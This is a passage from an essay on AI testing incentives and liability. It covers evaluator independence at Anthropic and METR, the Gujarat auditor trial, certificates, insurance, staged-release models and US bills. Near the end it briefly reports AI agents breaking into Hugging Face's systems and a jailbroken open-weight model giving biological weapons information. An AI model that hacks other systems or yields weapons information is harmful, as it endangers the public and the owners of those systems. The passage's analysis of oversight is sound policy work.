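Accenture's position at Anthropic is more awkward. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1bn in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should pay for evaluation but says no such system exists yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there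 are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Even if all of Anthropic's $1bn went to Accenture, $200m a year would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture hardly depends on the fee. The larger concern may be that a firm that builds products for clients on Anthropic's models would also lose if it found the models unsafe.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the companies it evaluates. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic compares its evaluators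 to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but the law gives those examiners their access, so a bank can't withdraw it.

METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it can't be critical. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned the company's warning threshold in November. But published criticism doesn't show whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher. The point about authority is stronger, because an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill may not pursue every disagreement.

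### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

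The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The same auditing firms often worked under both sets of rules, so replacing dishonest firms with honest ones doesn't fully explain the improvement. The plants also polluted less under the new rules, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

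In the example of the auditor with a £500,000 client, random assignment means the auditor no longer loses the client by reporting truthfully. If inspectors also repeat one audit in five and always find a false pass in the audits they repeat, hiding the fault costs the auditor £1m on average instead of £100,000. The trial introduced the changes together, so its results can't fully separate their effects. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might therefore achieve much less.

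Some of this should carry over to AI. A central fund could pay evaluators regardless of what they find, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating a test may be easier with AI than it was in Gujarat, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

The trial is less informative about faults that nobody knows how to find. Gujarat had numerical limits, and its auditors knew how to measure smoke. They reported falsely mostly because they had a conflict of interest, not because they lacked a good test. An AI evaluator without such a conflict can still miss a dangerous behaviour. Random assignment also needs a supply of qualified auditors, and few organisations can examine the most advanced models. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas an honest report on an AI model may change nothing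 if neither customers nor regulators act on it.

The comparison is closer for ordinary products, such as refund chatbots and hiring tools, because there are many of them, many people could learn to test them, and an auditor can count the wrong answers.

### How a certificate shifts responsibility

A certificate is a short statement that a product or company meets a standard. It can move responsibility from one company to another even when it does little to reduce harm.

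A certificate gives buyers a reason not to test. The travel agency believed there was a 30% chance of a fault in its chatbot, which made a round of test questions worth £7,800, more than its £5,000 cost. If a certificate convinces the agency that the chance is only 10%, it will value the round at £2,600 and skip it. This is a sensible saving if the certificate covered refund answers. But if it covered only data security, the chance of a refund error is still 30%, and the agency has skipped a test it needed.

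Buyers can easily mistake an audit or certificate for evidence that a product is accurate. The independent auditor's report that OpenAI offered its business customers in 2025 covered security, not accuracy. Certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can have a good process for reviewing risks and still sell a chatbot that gets a refund rule wrong.

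A certificate can serve as evidence of reasonable care, because judges in negligence cases consider what careful companies normally do. It may help the agency as well as the developer, since the agency can argue that it bought a certified product. If both arguments succeed, the traveller who lost £900 gets nothing from either. A court should therefore ask whether the certifier tested for the fault that caused the harm. Anthropic, at least, rejects this use of its own evaluators, writing that they don't reduce its accountability and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

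### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that gives a company legal protection for showing evidence of care. If the company meets certain conditions, it can't be sued for some kinds of harm, or it starts the lawsuit with an advantage. Several recent American proposals include a safe harbour for AI developers. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that approved private bodies certify AI developers, and an early version would have given certified developers some protection against claims for injury or property damage. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers that publish certain documents about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

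Colorado's 2024 act, which the state replaced before it took effect, would have given a defence to companies that both followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. This would have rewarded companies for looking for faults and given them less reason to stay ignorant. By contrast, a safe harbour for publishing documents rewards companies for describing whatever tests they happened to run.

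The level of the standard matters too. In the earlier accident model, each $1m unit of testing makes a $500m accident less likely. Suppose developers are strictly liable, but a law frees them from liability if they complete a set number of units.

| Developer | Without a safe harbour | Safe harbour at 8 units | Safe harbour at 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay for the whole accident | 15 units | 8 units | 15 units |
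| Can pay at most $100m | 6.9 units | 8 units | 6.9 units |

A safe harbour set at 8 units makes the poorer developer test slightly more, but the richer one cuts its testing by almost half. Expected harm from the richer developer's model rises from $5m to $20m, and the victims bear all of it. At 15 units, the richer developer keeps testing, but the poorer one finds the protection too expensive. A legislature would need to know which kind of developer it was dealing with and keep raising the standard as better tests appeared.

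"Safe harbor" can also mean protection for independent researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued when they test a model in ways its terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to punish good-faith research. This takes nothing away from victims and adds tests that the developer doesn't have to pay for.

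### Can the auditor be sued?

If an auditor carelessly approves a dangerous system, the company that hired it may have a contract claim, subject to any cap in the contract. Everyone else has a harder case. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their report but had not hired them. The court feared that one careless mistake could create unlimited liability to an unlimited number of people. Many American courts now allow a claim by someone the auditor knew would rely on the report. A report addressed to the travel agency could therefore give it a right to sue that a general web page would not.

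The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, although TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system. PIP went out of business, so many European patients sued the certifier. In 2017, the EU's highest court decided that a certifier doesn't generally have to make surprise visits or test the implants, but must act when it has evidence that something may be wrong. The court left liability to national law. The German claimant in that case lost, but a Paris appeal court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards women who had sued in France.

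If the victims of a bankrupt company can't sue its certifier, they may have nobody to sue. But an auditor that charges $500,000 can't safely guarantee a product that might do $500m of harm, and a nonprofit that charges nothing has even more reason to refuse. A sensible compromise might hold auditors liable, up to a limit they can insure, for tests they ran carelessly or falsely claimed to have run. The AI Act already requires the bodies that certify high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, unless their government takes on the risk. But most providers of these systems can certify themselves, so there is often no outside body to sue.

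### How insurance could reward testing

An insurer loses money if a product it covers fails, and it can ask for evidence before it sells a policy. Suppose the travel agency must refund every traveller whom its chatbot misleads. If the chatbot has a 30% chance of a fault that costs £30,000 a year, the agency's expected loss is £9,000. An insurer might charge £11,000 to cover that loss and its own costs. If the agency shows that it has asked the chatbot 500 refund questions and fixed any fault, the insurer might charge only £2,000. The tests and any repair cost £6,200 on average, which brings the agency's total to £8,200, so it saves £2,800 by testing.

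The insurer can also make testing a condition of the policy. For example, it could refuse to pay if the agency didn't repeat the questions after a model update. Because an insurer sees claims from many customers, it may learn much sooner than any one agency could which tests predict losses.

Insurance can't make up for missing tests if the insurer charges everyone the same price. An insured agency then has less reason to test than an uninsured one, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. A deductible, the part of each loss that the agency still pays, restores some of the incentive to test.

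Insurers also want to reduce claims, which doesn't always reduce harm. If the agency's terms stop most travellers from suing, the insurer has little to pay and little reason to ask for tests. It may even prefer a class-action waiver to 500 test questions, since the waiver is free. Insurance can therefore add to the pressure to test only where the agency is already liable.

### Exclusions and new policies

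Many insurers have so far responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* reports that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for 2026. A general business policy with these exclusions doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. Several large insurers have adopted these or similar exclusions. Some policies for company directors now have optional exclusions that apply to almost any use of AI.

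Advertising injury usually includes defamation, so a company whose AI summary falsely linked a publisher to scams, as Google's did, could lose cover for that claim. The exclusion matters less to the travel agency, because a general policy doesn't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss anyway. Honigman, a law firm, says that cyber policies focus on data breaches, and that cover for technology errors is meant for companies that sell technology, not those that use it. An agency could hold all three policies and still have to pay for the refunds itself.

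The law firm Honigman cites early reports that a fifth of commercial insurers saw an AI-related loss in 2025, and that policies paid in full for only about half of these losses. Honigman draws heavily on a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, published with Testudo, which sells AI insurance and so benefits when businesses worry about gaps in their coverage. But anyone can read the exclusions in the policy forms.

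There are also insurance policies specifically for AI. In 2025, a company called Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurer first assesses the system, then pays if its performance falls. If a chatbot gave 95% correct answers in the first assessment and later gave only 85%, the policy could pay out. This kind of cover requires someone to measure the system before launch, which a cautious buyer would want. But it may not help with errors that were there from the start, because a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time when assessed is still performing as expected if it makes errors at that rate later.

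Another company, AIUC, started in 2025 to combine a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. AIUC should lose money if certified agents fail, which gives it a reason to keep the standard strict, but it also has a reason to certify many customers. These products are new and, as Honigman notes, few vendors have bought them, so it is too early to know whether insured companies test more or cause less harm.

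### Why some losses are hard to insure

Insurance works well for losses that hit a few customers at a time. Suppose 1,000 travel agencies each have a 1% chance a year of losing £100,000. The insurer expects about ten claims a year, or £1m. If the losses are independent, £1.8m would cover all claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agencies use the same model, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a bad update that hits them all. The expected loss is still £1m a year, but the insurer now needs £100m ready. If keeping spare money available costs 5% a year, the insurer has to charge each agency almost £6,000, compared with about £1,040 when the losses are independent. Many agencies would go without insurance, though each has an expected loss of only £1,000 a year. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers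 could handle a $400m loss at one company, but not a failure by AI agents that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Rare losses are hard to price. The chance of ten years passing without a disaster is 90% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. An insurer can therefore learn very little about the right price from a decade without a disaster, and few AI products stay the same for even one year. An insurer that can't estimate the risk will probably charge too much, exclude the risk from coverage, or set a low limit on payouts.

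A separate problem is that losses could far exceed the insurance cover. Even a $1bn policy would cover less than 1% of a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's. The insurer might still require tests to limit its own payout, and some of those tests could prevent the larger disaster. But like a judgment-proof developer, the insurer would ignore any harm above what it has to pay.

### What is an uninsured indemnity worth?

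Suppose a software firm sells a chatbot to a hospital and promises to cover up to $2m in claims over the chatbot's answers. The firm has $200,000 to spare and its insurance excludes AI output, so the promise is worth at most $200,000. If the same bad update hits ten hospitals, each may get $20,000.

The hospital wouldn't learn this from the firm's insurance certificate, which usually proves only that a policy exists. Honigman advises customers to confirm that the policy covers AI errors and doesn't exclude them. Adding the hospital's name to the policy doesn't help if the policy excludes the loss. The hospital should also ask whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. If ten hospitals shared $2m of cover, each would get about $220,000, which is much more than $20,000 but far less than promised.

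Honigman also explains why vendors resist broader promises. A vendor that can't insure against its product's errors will try to limit its liability, which leaves the customer with the uninsured loss. If the hospital learns before signing that the indemnity is worth $20,000, it may be able to negotiate a lower price and spend the savings on testing the chatbot with its own cases.

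## Which changes in the rules would lead to enough testing?

An insurer has no reason to prevent harm above its policy limit, an auditor may depend on the company it audits, and a court acts only after harm has occurred. Legislators and scholars have proposed new rules to address these problems. Most deal with only one cause of under-investment.

| Proposal | Cause it addresses | Who must act differently | How it could fail |
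|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Harm falls on other people | Developer | The developer can't pay, or victims don't sue |
| Trial release, then official approval | Uncertain harm and optimistic developers | Developer and regulator | The regulator misjudges the risk, or the trial misses it |
| Punitive damages after smaller accidents | Losses too large to pay | Developer | No smaller accident comes first |
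| Liability shared among leading developers | Losses too large to pay | All leading developers | Each leaves the monitoring to the others |
| Fixed testing period | Racing | All developers | Companies wait without testing |
| Minimum standards for both model and product | Each company relies on the other | Developer and deployer | Nobody can measure safety well enough |
| Ban on one-sided contract terms | Customers can't recover their losses | Developer and deployer | Suing still costs too much |
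| Compulsory insurance | Losses too large to pay | Developer and insurer | Every customer pays the same price |

### A limited release before a full one

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies what a government should do when nobody yet knows how much harm an AI product will cause. Its model has one developer and two periods, the short run and the long run. In the short run, the developer can sell the product to everyone or try it on a limited group. In the long run, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the product.

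A trial does some harm of its own, because each user may hurt other people. But it can also reveal how harmful the product is. The chance that a trial with *m* users reveals this is

$$\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{a}$$

where *k* is the number of users that guarantees an answer and *a* is between 0 and 1. A lower *a* means that small trials are more informative. If one more user is likely to do more harm than good, the best trial size for society is

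$$m = k\left(\frac{a \Lambda N}{k}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

or *k*, if that is smaller. *N* is the population. Λ compares what society expects to gain per person in the long run from having the information with what it expects to lose on each trial user.

Suppose a million people would each pay $100 for a product in each period. There is a 20% chance that every user does $1,000 of harm to others, and otherwise they do none. The expected harm is $200 a user, twice the benefit. If a trial with 10,000 users is certain to show whether they do harm, *a* is 0.5 and the two periods count equally, the trial should include all 10,000.

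| Plan | Short run | Long run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release to everyone, withdraw if harmful | −$100m | $80m | −$20m |
| Try it on 10,000 users, then decide | −$1m | $80m | $79m |

A developer that bears none of the harm would skip the trial and keep selling even if the product turned out to be harmful. The problem is worse when users overlook harm to themselves, because they pay full price for a product that hurts them.

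When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as an example. Financial regulators already run similar trials, known as regulatory sandboxes. Britain started one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

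### Why making the developer pay may not be enough

In the example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to pay $200 for every user who brought in $100. It would therefore run the trial, as long as it agreed with society about the risk and could afford the damages.

But developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of harm is 5%, it expects to pay only $50 per user in damages, so it releases the product to everyone. Larger damages could offset its optimism, but a court would need to know how optimistic it was.

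A developer that judges the risk accurately may still be unable to pay for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping the developer's payments at its revenue. If the harm turns out to be $1,000 a user, the developer pays only the $100 it charged each user. Its expected payment is $20 a user, so it again releases to everyone.

A regulator could instead charge a tax before release, based on the harm it expects. This tax works better after the trial than before it. An optimistic developer puts too many people in the trial. To correct for that with a tax before the trial, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to what the developer believes, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

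A limit on the number of trial users avoids this difficulty. Every developer in the model, whatever it believes about the risk, wants to sell to at least as many people as the limit allows, so the regulator needs only its own estimate. After the trial, the regulator approves the product or orders its withdrawal. In the model this produces the best possible result, even when developers can't pay for the harm they cause.

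That conclusion judges what is best by the regulator's beliefs. If the true chance of harm in the example were 5%, releasing to everyone would have been worth $50m in the short run, and the trial would have cost society $49.5m of that. A small trial can also miss rare harms. The model has no deployers or rival developers, so it can't show how a trial requirement would affect the travel agency's own testing or a race between developers.

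### How the conclusion changed between versions

In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither official approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best result, even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm they caused, and this combination didn't require developers to get permission before releasing a product. By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had switched to recommending a trial followed by approval.

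Much of the change comes from different assumptions. In the 2023 model, the developer also chose how novel its product would be. Approval didn't stop the developer from choosing a design that was too risky, because it cared less than society about the harm. The 2026 model starts with a finished product, so this problem can't arise.

In the 2023 model, a trial also reveals the harm perfectly. A developer that learns its product would do ruinous harm knows it would lose all its revenue, so it withdraws the product. In the 2026 model, some doubt remains after the trial. Suppose there is still a 12% chance of $1,000 of harm per user. The expected harm is $120 per user, which exceeds the benefit of $100, but a developer that can lose at most $100 per user expects to pay only $12 and goes ahead. The later versions also include the disagreement about risk, which weakens liability further.

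So the 2026 result doesn't show that approval can replace liability. The 2023 argument for keeping both still applies for a legislator who worries about what companies choose to build. Guerreiro and colleagues write that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators, the two sides largely agree, and courts can enforce damages.

### Paying early for a disaster that hasn't happened

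In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another way to deal with losses too large to pay. He argues that courts should award punitive damages after a smaller accident if it shows that the developer also risked a much larger, uninsurable one.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of causing a $50m accident through the same fault. The developer can pay at most $20bn. The disaster's expected harm is $1bn, but the developer expects to pay only $20m of it. Because the smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening, a court could make up the missing $980m by adding $9.8bn to the damages for that accident. The developer can afford this, so it would have to consider nearly the whole risk before release.

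This works only if a smaller accident is likely to happen before the disaster. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance, the extra damages would have to be $98bn, which the developer couldn't pay. The developer might also prevent the smaller accident without making the disaster less likely, for example by blocking the one kind of request that leads to that accident. The damages therefore need to be largest where the same precautions would have reduced both risks.

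A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, their proposed awards would differ by a factor of 100. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 196 times the compensation. A developer that faced $9.8bn in damages over a $50m accident would also have a strong reason to hide the accident or settle in secret.

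Even so, a court that has seen a real failure knows more than a regulator did before release. And if damages could be collected before a disaster, a developer would no longer gain from being too poor to pay afterwards.

### Would developers watch each other or rely on each other?

Friedman proposes that when one leading developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. American states already do something similar with insurance companies, which contribute when a competitor becomes insolvent. Friedman's proposal would get victims more money and give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

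In the earlier accident model, a developer that could pay at most $100m of a $500m accident stopped after 6.9 units of testing. Suppose four other developers share the remaining $400m equally. The first developer still has only $100m at stake, so it still stops at 6.9 units. At that level of testing, the other four expect to pay a total of $20m. If the first developer did 15 units, that total would fall to $4m. The extra testing costs about $8m, so if the four split that cost equally, each would spend about $2m to reduce its expected payment by $4m.

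But none of them would pay the $8m alone, and each would prefer to contribute nothing while the other three paid. So although shared liability gives developers a joint reason to monitor each other, they would need a binding agreement to do it. Friedman expects them to negotiate safety practices, outside audits and joint insurance that offers more cover to safer members, and suggests an exemption from competition law in case that law would prevent this. Developers would also have to let rivals inspect work they now keep secret.

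Developers relying on each other is a bigger danger if the others start paying too soon. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the other developers pay only after the responsible one has run out of money. This may sometimes be unwise, since a bankrupt developer's staff and technology could go to a less careful company. But if the others took over after the first $50m, the developer in the example would stop at 3.5 units of testing instead of 6.9. Friedman suggests treating early help as a loan the developer must repay.

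How the developers split the cost matters too. Friedman wants riskier companies to pay more, but proposes to estimate risk from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. Testing more doesn't lower any of these, so a careful developer could pay more than a smaller, careless one. A better formula would include test results or past incidents, though those are harder to compare.

Even under shared liability, five companies that could each pay $100bn would together cover about 3% of a loss as large as the pandemic's cost to the United States. Shared liability also depends on courts first finding the responsible developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

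### Would a waiting period help?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a proposal aimed more directly at the race. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. annawang's proposed minimum delay would apply to internal use more generally.

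A mandatory waiting period lowers the cost of testing. In the accident model, each unit of testing cost a racing developer $4m, including $3m in business lost to rivals. If all developers have to wait long enough to run 15 units, testing during the wait loses them no business to rivals, so each unit costs only $1m.

| Racing developer | Units of testing without the wait | With the wait |
|---|---|---|
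| Bears the whole loss | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Can pay at most $100m | 0 | 6.9 |
| Bears 10% of the loss | 0 | 3.5 |

A waiting period helps all three developers, but only the one that bears the whole loss tests enough. The others leave the model idle for part of the wait. The waiting period therefore needs to be combined with either liability or a rule about what companies must do while they wait. Nor does a waiting period remove the cost of delay if an important rival is in a country without the rule.

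The right length for a wait depends on the fault. A ninety-day wait would reveal many problems that appear only in week-long tasks, but it might be far too long for a minor update. Amodei's wait applies to models that help develop other models, so it wouldn't require anyone to test a travel chatbot's refund answers.

### What the US bills would change

Several bills in Congress deal with who must test AI systems or who must pay when those systems cause harm. Any that haven't passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can introduce them again.

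| Proposal | Whom it covers | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers and deployers | Product liability for AI systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers of advanced models | Government testing before release |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill (July 2026) | Large frontier developers | Independent audits and transparency reports |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Developers and operators of agents | Civil and criminal liability for hacking |
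| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Developers | Easier lawsuits by third parties |

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) has separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability and unconscionable limits on liability. Its sponsors, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, say it would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). That would settle a question on which American courts have disagreed.

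The evaluation act comes closest to the approval system in the 2026 economic model. It would make testing by the Department of Energy mandatory for developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that developers would need approval as well as testing. The programme would test for risks such as loss of control and the erosion of civil liberties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and his co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

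Hawley announced the bill on agents on 29 September, after the year's hacking incidents, and introduced it with Chris Murphy. 葉 (2026) summarises its terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The words "should have known" mean that a developer could not avoid liability simply by choosing not to test. Murphy says executives could go to prison, which would deter them even at a company that could not afford to pay damages.

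For OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the main question under this bill would probably be whether the safeguards were reasonable, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The bill wouldn't help with errors that involve no hacking. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is broader. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It could therefore help someone like the traveller's friend, if it covers purely financial losses.

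Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. A 20% chance of serious harm would justify a limited trial in the economic model, but it might not count as an imminent risk under the bill. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

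Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage. The harm can come from a single event or add up over any twelve months, so a series of smaller accidents could reach the threshold. The bill covers only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, not deployers or users. It would increase the developer's share of the loss, but strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has.

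### The case against wider liability

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that limited liability has helped many American technologies develop, including software, rocket launches and COVID vaccines. Ball fears that lawsuits could halt software's growth, and compares them to a casino in which only a few claimants win large sums.

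Ball would prefer companies to divide foreseeable risks by contract. A developer might promise generous compensation to a florist but less to a hospital, where errors cost more. AI systems could negotiate the terms quickly, even for small customers. Developers that took part would get protection from lawsuits but would have to publish basic test results. Ball's approach has an advantage over a single liability rule because the price of the contract could reflect both how the system is used and how well it was tested.

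The main difficulty, as one reader wrote in reply to the essay, is that an injured outsider has no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders. But the two companies negotiating a contract have little reason to offer outsiders much, so the law would have to set a minimum. Ball accepts that legislators could set minimum standards for these contracts.

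Ball also argues that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. This is a good objection to relying on lawsuits alone, but it strengthens the case for testing before release. Ball's suggestions for catastrophic risks include technical standards and a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's. Ball does not defend doing nothing either, because courts could extend liability to AI without a vote by a legislature.

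Uncertain standards can also lead companies to choose the wrong tests. Suppose a developer can afford one more $1m test. A familiar test would prevent $0.5m of harm and, because judges recognise it, would lower the developer's expected damages by $2m. A new one would prevent $3m of harm but lower expected damages by only $0.8m. The developer will run the familiar test, even though it isn't worth its cost to society. Strict liability for the full loss would remove this distortion, because the new test would then save the developer $3m. At the September hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call. He also defended the common law as flexible enough for new situations, but that flexibility may be of little help to a developer that wants to know today how much testing is enough.

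Courts are slow, but rules written in advance can become outdated. Friedman gives the example of an audit requirement that applies only above a certain model size and so misses smaller models that later become dangerous. That is a reason to let a regulator update the tests, although doing so also gives companies more to lobby about.

Small firms have a stronger complaint, because a required test that costs $2m would take 40% of the revenue of a developer that earns $5m a year, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10bn. Exempting small firms protects competition but leaves some dangerous products untested. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. A public fund that paid for small developers' tests would partly answer this objection without excusing anyone from testing.

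Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often earn nothing from users, so they can't add the cost of possible harm to a price. They also can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and make AI more transparent. Outsiders can also test these models without the developer's permission. But users can remove the models' safeguards, and the security firm Mindgard got one open-weight model, Kimi K3, to give dangerous information about biological weapons.

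If a release is irreversible, the case for testing first is stronger. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as a special case in which the regulator should simply allow releases whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. An open-weight developer could instead offer the model through its own website for a while and publish the weights only if the results are good.

Delay can also do harm. If a medical model would save 20 lives a day, 1,800 people would die because of a 90-day wait, and nobody will sue on their behalf. A regulator may therefore demand too much testing if it is blamed for harmful products but not for missed benefits. A limited trial reduces the harm from delay, since some patients can use the model while testing continues, and the regulator could give priority to those with the most to gain. The objection to delay is weaker for a product that only saves its users time.

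Several Republican senators at the September hearing, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, made a different argument about delay, that the United States must keep up with China, Roll Call reports. A domestic rule can't make a Chinese developer wait, so this objection has force against long delays for every model. It has much less force against a test of a few days or making companies pay for break-ins into other people's computers.
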